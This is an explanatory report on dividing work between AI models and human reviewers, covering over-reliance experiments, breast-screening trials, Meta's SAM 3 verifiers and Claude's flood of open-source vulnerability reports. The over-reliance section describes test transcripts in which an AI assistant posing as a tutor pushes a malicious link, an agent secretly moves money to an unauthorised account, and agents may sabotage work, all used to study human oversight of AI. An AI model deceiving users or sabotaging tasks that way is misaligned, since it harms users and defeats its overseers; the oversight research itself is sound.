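Xu and colleagues tested the model's help on a wider range of questions, the 122 test questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. In their first method, 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

About two-thirds of this gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, although it had answered only 46 of the 122 correctly. On those 46, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the questions the model got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, but the increase was not statistically significant. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when its answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

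Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition because people did no worse on the model's errors than they had unaided. The suggestions helped people copy right answers but did little to help them reject wrong ones.

The suggestions worked best when people could check them quickly. For instance, a person who had read a long story and had a specific answer in mind could go back and find the passage that supported it. The suggestions did harm on tedious tasks, such as working through a deeply nested logical expression, where some people apparently used the suggestion as a shortcut. On some reasoning and science questions, people seemed to fix on the first suggestion even though the second was correct.

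### Handing people part of the task

In the second method, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. People had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and could correct its answers to the rest. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

| Questions | Number | People unaided | Subtask method | Model alone |
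|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that need several web searches | 20 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| Reading a long story | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Deception by an AI assistant | 17 | 52.9% | 0% | 82.4% |
| All 122, including other types | 122 | 35.2% | 29.5% | 37.7% |

The method suits questions made of separate steps. For example, if the task is to identify a politician from several dates, a person can look up each fact the model is unsure of, and the model can combine them. On long stories, the model answered almost all of the subtasks itself and did just as well alone, so the gain there is not evidence that human help works. On the science questions, the steps depended on one another and needed expert knowledge. The model sometimes answered every subtask confidently and still reached the wrong conclusion.

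In the deception task, people were supposed to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, but the method produced subtasks that did not address this question. In one conversation, an assistant posing as a gardening tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model divided this conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payments. The model answered all 14 itself, and none were about whether the agent was acting suspiciously, so reviewers could not use them to correct a mistake on that question.

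Shi and colleagues changed the method to make the model explain how each subtask related to the purpose of the review, and the collapse did not recur. On transcripts of AI agents that might be sabotaging their work, people were 71.7% accurate with this version, compared with about 61% unaided. That only matched the accuracy of the model, Gemini 3 Flash, on its own. The two studies also used different models and people, so the new instruction may not be the only reason for the improvement.

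### A steady average with fewer corrections

Shi and colleagues also tried a version of the first method with three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. They put the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence to make people less inclined to defer to its top answer. The table shows the majority vote of three people on all 3,957 questions. Some of its figures are calculated from the published ones.

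| | Sonnet: no help | Sonnet: three answers | Gemini: no help | Gemini: subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People right, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| People right where the model was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| People right where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Opportunity (only people right) | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Oracle choosing between people and model | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

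With either kind of help, overall accuracy changed by no more than two points, but people corrected about 40% fewer of the model's errors because help made their answers more like the model's. If people had copied Sonnet on every question, their accuracy would have risen from 62.5% to 65.3%, but they would have corrected none of its errors. The subtask group's answers became more like Gemini's. The group's average accuracy rose by two points, but the highest accuracy any router could achieve by choosing between people's answers and Gemini's fell by five points.

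How much this matters depends on how the final answer is chosen. If the person's answer is always final, overall accuracy is the right measure, and the subtask group did slightly better than Gemini's 63.4%. If a router chooses between the two answers, much of the improvement is redundant, because the router would often have kept the model's right answer anyway. Shi and colleagues tested this on 1,936 questions with a router that compared the two confidence scores. Routing removed most of the gain on questions the model got right. On questions the model got wrong, the combined system was still 7.2 points less accurate with the three-answer help than without it. With subtasks, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

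Showing people alternatives did little to stop them from deferring to the model's top answer. When that answer was wrong but one of the other two on the list was right, people picked the right one only 11% of the time on one deception dataset and 16% on a dataset of user preferences. In one case, a simulated trading agent told its manager about the insider tips it had received. Three unaided people correctly judged the report honest. Three others, who saw arguments for both answers, all called it deceptive, but with less confidence than the unaided group. They seem to have followed the model's answer despite doubting it.

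When people used the subtask method on the questions about cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so they mostly reviewed its answers rather than doing the subtasks themselves.

These comparisons have weaknesses. Shi and colleagues could not show that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, and each kind of help used a different model. The models that gave the help could not search the web, but the versions used for comparison could on two of the datasets. This difference probably explains much of the 26-point fall in accuracy on factual search questions among people who saw three answers. But accuracy also fell on tasks where search was not an issue. People refused 89.7% of unsafe detailed plans for a household robot when unaided, 81.2% with three answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

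### Ways to keep people's corrections

The simplest remedies for over-reliance are warnings and bonuses for accuracy, but neither was enough. The fact-checkers over-relied on the model's verdicts despite repeated warnings. Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the cases the model got wrong by about 6 percentage points, to 67.1%. Raters who were offered the same bonus but saw the model's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those cases, so lack of effort does not fully explain over-reliance.

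Reviewers can be required to **judge before seeing the model's advice**. This is a "cognitive forcing" step, which interrupts people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, such steps have reduced over-reliance but often made the interface harder to use and less satisfying. Shi and colleagues recommend testing the judge-first approach but did not test it themselves.

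Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the model's may rely on the model too little. In the medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the model's, and many then rejected good advice. Those studies had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so it is unclear whether the order caused this. Answering first also takes more work, since a reviewer of boxes would have to draw each one on the bare image. Asking for a first answer on only a random sample of items takes less work, and it also lets the designer measure how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's.

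**Showing evidence without a verdict** has the best direct support, which comes from the fact-checking experiment with less practised raters. That experiment covered only one task and one model, and the benefit disappeared in the later wave. For images, the nearest equivalent might be to show an enlarged view of a doubtful edge, or earlier and later frames of a video, and hide the detector's line until the reviewer has placed their own. None of these experiments tested such a display.

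**Teaching reviewers where the model fails** aims to improve their judgement of when to overrule it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to find the lessons automatically. They first record people's answers without the model, and how often people use its answers when they can. An algorithm then looks for groups of similar cases in which people would do better by following a simple rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore it". The value of a rule is

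gain = errors people make now − errors they would make by following the rule

Suppose that on 100 photographs of highways at night, the model makes 40 errors and people alone make 15. If people use the model's answer on 60 of them, chosen without regard to whether it is right, they make 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 15 = 30 errors. Teaching them to ignore the model on these photographs would prevent 15 of those errors. On 100 photographs of city streets by day, the model makes 10 errors, people alone make 20, and people already use the model's answer on 90. They make 11 errors, so teaching them always to use the model's answer would prevent only one. The method therefore concentrates on the cases where people's habits cause the most avoidable errors, which are not always the ones where the model is weakest.

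A language model then describes each group in words. To make the description more precise, the algorithm looks for a case outside the group that fits the description well and a case inside the group that fits it badly, then prompts the language model to revise it. In one example, the first description mentioned highways at night, and later versions added that they were empty of cars. Reviewers learn the resulting rules in a training session before they start work.

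Mozannar and colleagues tested the training on people judging whether noisy road photographs contained a traffic light. It raised the accuracy of people working with the model by 5.2% compared with no training. On multiple-choice questions, the same kind of training had no effect, and showing people the recommendations without training them made them less accurate. This is possibly because reviewers can easily recognise a highway at night but find it harder to spot the kinds of question a language model gets wrong.

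Later work suggests what such lessons might contain. In conversations where an AI assistant had a hidden aim, Xu and colleagues found that people detected attempts to coax out a researcher's email address that the model missed, while the model detected suspicious links that people missed. But these patterns came from few cases, and the routing rules that Shi and colleagues based on such findings did not work reliably on new tasks. A team that wants to train its reviewers should therefore derive the rules from its own pipeline and test them on held-out cases.

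## Results from breast screening, image labelling and software security

Most experiments on routing and displays used paid participants and a fixed set of test cases. Pipelines in daily use also have to handle varying workloads with limited staff. Breast screening, image labelling and software security differ greatly in workload and staffing.

### The Swedish trial: one reader or two

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, which takes a lot of scarce expert time. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) in Sweden tested whether AI scores could be used to decide which examinations need two readers. The AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious regions for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read each of the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists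 read every examination without AI.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reports the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

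| | One or two readers with AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. Every examination still had at least one reader, so the saving could not exceed 50%, and 44% implies that about one examination in eight had two readers. An early analysis of the first 80,033 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found that 2.2% of women were recalled for further tests with AI and 2.0% without it. The rate of false alarms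 was 1.5% in both groups.

The trial mainly tested whether removing the second reader from most examinations would cause more cancers to be missed. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit of the interval was just below that, so the new arrangement passed. The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, since chance alone would often produce a difference of this size (p = 0.41). The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger than 2 cm (38 against 48), but the researchers present these counts only as a description.

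The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it needs careful reading. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so

sensitivity with AI = 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

sensitivity without AI = 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431 = 78.4%. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, rather than from the reduction of about 11 in interval cancers. Some of the 65 additional cancers not offset by this reduction would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Chance differences between the groups may also explain part of the 65.

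### The German study: tags and a safety net

PRAIM, an observational study, followed ordinary screening at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could use either their usual software or a viewer with an AI system from Vara, a company where some of the researchers work. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its readers used the AI viewer.

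The AI system tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag before they started reading. The most suspicious 1.5% had a "safety net". The radiologist first judged the examination without help, and if they considered it normal, the viewing software showed an alert with the suspicious region and prompted them to reconsider. The remaining examinations had neither a tag nor an alert.

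Letting radiologists choose the software caused a serious problem for the analysis. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the comparison group received more of the suspicious cases. The researchers learned of this during the study and changed their analysis to correct for it.

The researchers first estimated e, the chance that the radiologists would use the viewer for an examination, given who the radiologists were and whether the examination was tagged "normal". They then gave each examination in the AI group a weight of 1 − e and each one in the comparison group a weight of e. Suppose a pair of radiologists used the viewer for 80 of 100 tagged examinations. Then e is 0.8, so the 80 examinations count for 0.2 each and the other 20 count for 0.8 each, and both groups have a total weight of 16. After weighting,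 the groups have the same mix of radiologists and tags.

| Per 1,000 women | AI viewer used | AI viewer not used |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Weighting roughly doubles the difference in cancers found and reverses the difference in recalls. The weighted increase in cancers found is 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), while the difference in recalls could be due to chance. Adjusting for age, breast density and screening round as well did not change the estimate for cancers. The conclusion still depends on whether the weighting captured everything that influenced the choice of software.

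Radiologists in the study saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their judgement after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the weighted difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second reader might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts.

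Among the 154,891 examinations tagged "normal" in the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged examination, or about 84 hours of one radiologist's time per cancer found. The researchers calculated that if the software had cleared these examinations by itself, radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read. Recalls would have been 15% lower than in the comparison group, and cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher instead of 17.6% higher. This calculation counts only cancers that screening found. Follow-up on interval cancers will show how many the AI and the radiologists both missed.

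More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, which is confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but this increase could be due to chance. In MASAI, however, the expert panel describes most of the additional cancers as small and invasive.

### What each study can establish

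Random assignment balances two groups on average, even on factors nobody recorded. The additional cancers found in MASAI are therefore good evidence that the new arrangement finds more cancers than two radiologists without AI. But the trial tested the arrangement as a whole, so it cannot separate the effects of the score and the marks. It also used one AI system at four sites in southwest Sweden. PRAIM is weaker evidence of cause and effect, but it covers more sites, equipment from five manufacturers and radiologists who used the AI as they liked.

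Neither study had a group in which the AI decided alone, so neither can establish complementarity. That comparison matters because AI alone can outperform a single radiologist. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The system detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, but had slightly lower specificity (94.3% compared with 95.2%).

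### Cancers that are hard for both

AI is most valuable as an additional reader if it finds the cancers that radiologists miss. Amoei and colleagues, who proposed the paired-error audit, cite a 2024 mammography study in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* allows a rough estimate of this overlap in Norwegian screening. It compares two versions of an AI system that scores examinations from 1 to 10, and counts how many cancers got the top score.

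| Share of cancers with a score of 10 | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |

The AI gave its top score to about half as large a share of the cancers that radiologists had missed as of those they had found. If the AI and the radiologists missed cancers independently, the two rows would be about equal. The newer version improved only on cancers that radiologists already find. An evaluation based only on screen-detected cancers would have shown an improvement that adds little to what radiologists can do.

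A shared blind spot explains at most part of the gap, because no reader could have found the interval cancers that grew after the screening examination or were too small to see at the time. AI systems also recognised many interval cancers that people had missed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software used in MASAI recognised about half of interval cancers. Google's system detected a quarter.

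Even when the AI gives a high score to a past mammogram on which a cancer was missed, using it at the time might not have caught the cancer, because many healthy women also get high scores and a radiologist still has to decide whom to recall. This may help explain why MASAI did not show a clear fall in interval cancers.

When AI and radiologists have difficulty with the same cancers, routing by AI score can remove the second reader from the cancers that are hardest to find. In MASAI, examinations with an AI score below 10 went to a single reader. If the older version's figures applied there, 13% of the cancers that radiologists usually find would have gone to one reader, compared with 55% of those they usually miss. The trial's interval cancer results suggest that any resulting losses in detection were no larger than the gains elsewhere. A programme could still have two radiologists read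 a random sample of low-scoring examinations to find out what a single reader misses.

### Image labelling: AI takes over the checking

SAM 3, a model from Meta, takes an image and a short phrase, such as "red umbrella", and draws a mask over every object that fits the phrase. A mask is the exact set of pixels an object covers. *SAM 3* (2025) describes the "data engine" that produced the very large number of labelled images needed to train the model.

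The model proposes masks for the objects in an image that fit a given phrase. Each mask is checked for quality, and the image is then checked for "exhaustivity", meaning that every matching object has a mask. If a mask is poor or missing, a person corrects the image. People originally did both checks as well as the corrections. Meta then trained an AI verifier for each check, which left people mainly with the images that needed correction.

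The mask-quality verifier receives the image with the mask drawn on it, the phrase and written instructions, and selects one of five answers. It learns from people's answers to the same question. Corrections provide more examples, because a mask that a person added by hand is presumably good, and an image that a person has finished has no masks missing. Meta first trained a common model on more than 200 million image-text pairs from both tasks, then refined a separate copy for each task on about 10 million high-quality human answers.

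The verifiers more than doubled the data engine's throughput. If people's time was the limit, each finished image took less than half as much of it as before. Suppose people check each of 100 images twice, at 20 seconds per check, and spend two minutes correcting each of the 30 that need it. They spend 4,000 seconds checking and 3,600 correcting, so handing all the checking to the verifiers raises throughput by a factor of 7,600/3,600 = 2.1. After that, any further gain has to come from a model that makes fewer mistakes or from quicker corrections.

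The paid workers in the 2015 experiments were poor at judging whether any object still lacked a box. The division of labour in Meta's engine suits reviewers like them, because an AI verifier makes that judgement and people receive images in which something is probably missing. Knowing this should make the search easier, though *SAM 3* does not measure that effect separately.

Throughput measures how many labels the engine produces, not their quality. Because the verifiers learn from people's answers, they can pick up people's habits, such as the tolerance for oversized boxes that Strafforello and colleagues observed. A verifier's mistake can also do more harm than a person's isolated slip because it can recur across millions of images. If a verifier passes images in which some kind of object is incompletely labelled, no person will see them, and the next SAM model will learn to leave those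 objects out. Random human checks of the accepted images would detect this.

SAM 3 with the verifiers was consistently better than SAM 3 alone at finding all the objects that fit a phrase, so one model can usefully check another without a person. Meta expects SAM 3 and the verifiers to be able to label more images without human help as both improve.

### Software security: more findings than people can check

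In software security, the detector is a model that searches a program's source code for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. The reviewers are security specialists, who try to reproduce each finding, and the program's maintainers, who decide whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, fix it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software.

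| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The firms had reviewed 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. This rate does not necessarily apply to the other 83%, because Anthropic prioritises findings that look severe. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

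Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing software flaws with AI. VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixes. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) counts 4,866 findings reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. Both figures come from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each finding the company has reported or plans to report. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the 629 in the table is higher than VulnCheck's count because it includes every finding for which maintainers have released a fix, while only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but even 629 is only 12% of the findings reported.

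The backlog is also growing. Between VulnCheck's reviews in September and November, the number of candidates rose by 11,813, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's broader count of patches was 421 at the time of the first review. That count had risen by 208 by the second review, so Claude produced about 57 new candidates for each additional patch. Patches take time, and some candidates are duplicates or mistakes, but the difference is too large for these to explain it all.

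Waiting creates extra work. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,650 between the two reviews. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding the same flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says many were duplicates of its own findings. If so, better automatic sorting could have removed them before they reached anyone.

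In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans projects whose maintainers sign up for it. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's limited capacity to check findings as part of the background to the launch. Maintainers who use the service receive findings without waiting for an outside firm, but they have to do the checking themselves.

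### What 45 reports contained

One of the projects that signed up was curl, a widely used program and code library for transferring data over the internet. On 5 November, its maintainers received 45 vulnerability reports at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how they sorted the reports.

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
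| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

These figures replace an earlier count in VulnCheck's review, made when the maintainers had assessed only some of the reports. The model had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases but had usually given it the wrong name, so most of the errors were what object detection would call wrong classes. The report that was completely wrong recommended replacing correct code with code that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

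The model is therefore 91% accurate for someone who wants to improve the code and would count all 41 problems, but 11% accurate for someone who has to issue security warnings and would count only five. The curl maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, partly to cope with the number of reports, so their workload influenced the reference labels.

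Accurate reports can take longer to review than bad ones. Maintainers can dismiss an invented flaw quickly, but they have to understand a plausible one to tell whether it is dangerous. In slides titled *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days, while fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick. The reports from OSS Scanner were very long. Many came with a proposed patch, but most fixes still required a person to analyse the problem. Eleven of the bugs remained unfixed on 18 November.

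### When detection grows and review capacity does not

If reports arrive faster than people can assess them, then

growth of the backlog = (reports arriving per week − reports assessed per week) × weeks

In September 2025, curl's security team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). For several days in October 2026, it received about ten a day (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*). At four hours per report, the earlier rate would take about 14 hours a week. The later rate would take 280 hours, the full working time of seven people, leaving no time to fix the flaws or develop the program.

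Review also costs far more than detection. Stenberg's slides quote an estimate from the security company Contrast Security for a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. An AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to check, about 400 times as much. A cheaper or more thorough scan would increase the imbalance.

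Claude's severity ratings were little help in ranking the findings. Garrity reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the two highest severity levels and the maintainers put 51.3% there. A reviewer who checks only the findings Claude rated "high" or "critical" would therefore skip less than a tenth of these findings. The high share is partly due to Anthropic choosing severe findings to report first. For curl, Claude rated 44 of the 45 reports as low severity, which was more realistic but no more useful for ranking them.

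Maintainers also cannot ignore the reports. Most are accurate, as Stenberg (2026) points out in *ignore the slop*, and a real vulnerability is dangerous whoever found it. If a project refuses to register a vulnerability in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, the reporter can appeal and someone else will register it.

The curl team has instead tried to spread the work and reduce the amount coming in. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from 26 October the team would handle reports of low and medium severity in public, so that volunteers could help assess them. He expects this to divide the work among more people but not to reduce the work per report. Handling reports in public also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before a fix is available, so the team keeps more serious flaws private. The team also limited each contributor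 to two open proposals for code changes.

### Why people became the limit in only one of the three

| | Breast screening | Image labelling | Software security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the right answer becomes known | Biopsies, and cancers diagnosed later | Human annotators' answers | Judgement of security firms and maintainers |
| What decides which cases people see | A score in MASAI; in PRAIM, people read everything | The verdicts of two AI verifiers | Severity ratings, review capacity and maintainers' requests |
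| What happened to human work | 44% less reading in MASAI | Less than half as much per image | More reports than maintainers could handle |

Breast screening has by far the most trustworthy outcome data, because a biopsy result does not depend on what the AI or the radiologist thought of the image. But counting the cancers that both missed takes two years. In the other two pipelines, people judge what the right answer is. Meta can measure whether its verifiers agree with annotators, but not whether the annotators share a mistake. In software, a working attack would prove that a flaw is dangerous, but the flaw may still be dangerous if nobody manages to build one.

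The pipelines also differ in who controls the amount of work. The number of mammograms depends on how many women attend screening, so a better AI system does not create more of them, and readers can spend the time they save on easy ones on the rest. Meta decides how many images enter its data engine and can match that number to what its annotators can handle. Maintainers of open-source software don't control how many scans are run or reports are sent, since anyone with a capable model can search their code. Accurate detectors reduced people's work in breast screening and image labelling but increased it in software security.

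A designer whose detector can produce almost unlimited findings should therefore remove duplicates, test each finding, and send reviewers only as many as they can handle. KIberblick runs a small scanning service on this principle. It cross-checked each of its 120 findings in 15 projects before reporting them, and says that maintainers have fixed 80%. The projects and flaws may have been easier than Anthropic's, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Human review is still a bottleneck, but checking in advance moves the work from the maintainers to the people who chose to run the scan.

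## Checking the division as models and reviewers change

A routing rule depends on how accurate the model and the reviewers each are on the items sent to reviewers. Both accuracies change after launch as developers replace the model, the incoming data stop resembling the training data, and reviewers gain skill, tire or leave.

### How a good division goes wrong

Suppose a pipeline handles 10,000 items a month and sends people the 1,500 on which the model is least confident. People are right on 71% of these (1,065 items) and the model on 60% (900), so review adds 165 right answers, which raises the pipeline's accuracy by 1.65 percentage points. A new model then reaches 75% on the same items (1,125). If its confidence scores for them still fall below the old threshold, people continue to review them and get 60 fewer right than the model would, so review now lowers accuracy by 0.6 points and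 costs as much as before.

Ending all review would recover those points but could give up a smaller gain from reviewing the hardest items. Suppose the new model is right on 200 of the 400 hardest items and people are right on 240. Lowering the threshold to send people only those 400 would yield 40 more right answers than ending review, for about a quarter of the review work.

When a detector's confidence scores become poorly calibrated, more of its errors can score high enough to skip human review. A detector might be right on 95% of its high-scoring boxes in summer but 85% in snow, with equally high scores. The error rate among these unreviewed boxes would triple, while the review queue would look normal.

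Reviewers change with practice too. The fact-checkers hired by Jain and colleagues improved so much that the model's quotations no longer helped them. Reviewers' reliance on the model also adjusts too slowly. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, research on diagnostic aids generally finds that people depend more on an aid as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants.

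### Reviewers rarely notice a failing model

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers would raise the alarm if the model got worse. They had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation, but its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

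Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and these first answers did not get significantly worse. But in the last block this group's final accuracy was 52%, versus 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Every recommendation in that block was wrong, so the group can only have lost accuracy by changing right answers to wrong ones.

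Afterwards, 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when asked about changes. Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. The system's decline was much steeper than most real ones, and in the last block the sound and the picture came from different recordings, so the experiment does not show how people respond to a slow drift, which would presumably be harder to notice.

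### What to re-measure, and in what order

The team therefore has to measure the change itself. It can start with the checks that use no reviewer time and stop early if nothing has changed.

1. Run the model on a fixed labelled sample that never enters training, and on a fresh labelled sample of current data. If accuracy changes on both, the model has changed. If it falls only on the fresh sample, the data have.
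2. Check the calibration and AUROC of its scores for each important group, such as distant pedestrians, and refit the calibration curve if necessary.
3. Count how many items the old threshold now routes, and measure the model's accuracy on them.
4. Have people judge a sample of those items without seeing the model's output.
5. Choose a new threshold, and measure the gain on items that played no part in choosing it.
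6. Test the display again, since the best choice may have changed.

The first three steps are necessary after every model update. The fourth is also necessary when staff or instructions change, even if the model has not changed.

Small samples can't settle close comparisons. When people and the model judge the same n items, the margin of error on the difference between their accuracies is roughly

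1.96 × √(share of items on which exactly one is right / n)

If that share is 30%, a sample of 300 gives a margin of 6 points, which is too wide to tell 71% from 75%. The team would need about 720 items to reduce the margin to 4 points.

A decline in reviewers' performance can matter as much as a decline in the model's. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of US food assistance, AI flags and ordinary review together brought 26 jurisdictions below the error target when the AI flagged 80% of detectable errors and reviewers corrected 80% of the real errors flagged to them. The number fell to 25 when the AI flagged only 60%, and to 24 when reviewers corrected only 60%.

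### The labelling loop

In an annotation pipeline, the boxes that reviewers correct train the next detector, which then proposes new boxes for them to correct. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues expect this cycle to improve both the labels and the uncertainty estimates, but it can also preserve mistakes. If reviewers overlook half-hidden cars that the detector missed, the next detector learns to treat such cars as background and proposes no boxes for them either.

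A simple model shows how far this could go. Let x be the share of objects the detector misses, r the share of those that reviewers add, b the share it would miss even with complete labels, and c the share of the labels' omissions that it learns to repeat. If the pipeline relabels the whole training set in each round, then

next x = b + c(1 − r)x

and the share settles at b / (1 − c(1 − r)). With b = 10% and c = 0.8, reviewers who find 30% of the missed objects end up with a detector that misses 23%. Reviewers who find 80% end up with one that misses 12%. The errors compound but level off, and the level depends heavily on how well people search.

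Researchers have measured only parts of this loop. The best evidence on inherited errors comes from *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), in which 290 users of a medical labelling app judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous cells. In one condition, labels based on nine yes-or-no judgements per image missed 28% of the blasts. Image classifiers trained on those labels inherited most of the omissions, missing 24% of blasts on new images. When the researchers corrected the labels for people's bias, classifiers trained on them missed fewer blasts and had much better calibrated confidence, which gives the beneficial cycle some support. But the study covered only one round of training, and it tested identifying objects rather than locating their edges.

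| Claim about the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Coloured borders improve the labels | Measured on KITTI, though the gain shrinks after adjustment for the initial boxes |
| Reviewers edit boxes marked certain less often | Measured on KITTI |
| A model learns the omissions in its labels | Measured for one round on blood cells |
| Better labels improve calibration | Measured for class confidence on blood cells; argued for box edges |
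| Gains or errors build up over several rounds | Argued |
| Calibration is poorest on the images chosen for review | Argued for this pipeline from earlier work on calibration |

Choosing uncertain images for review also affects recalibration. The reviewed images would contain few low-uncertainty boxes, so the team could not use a curve fitted only to them to tell whether boxes marked certain had become less accurate. The team should fit the curve to a random sample instead.

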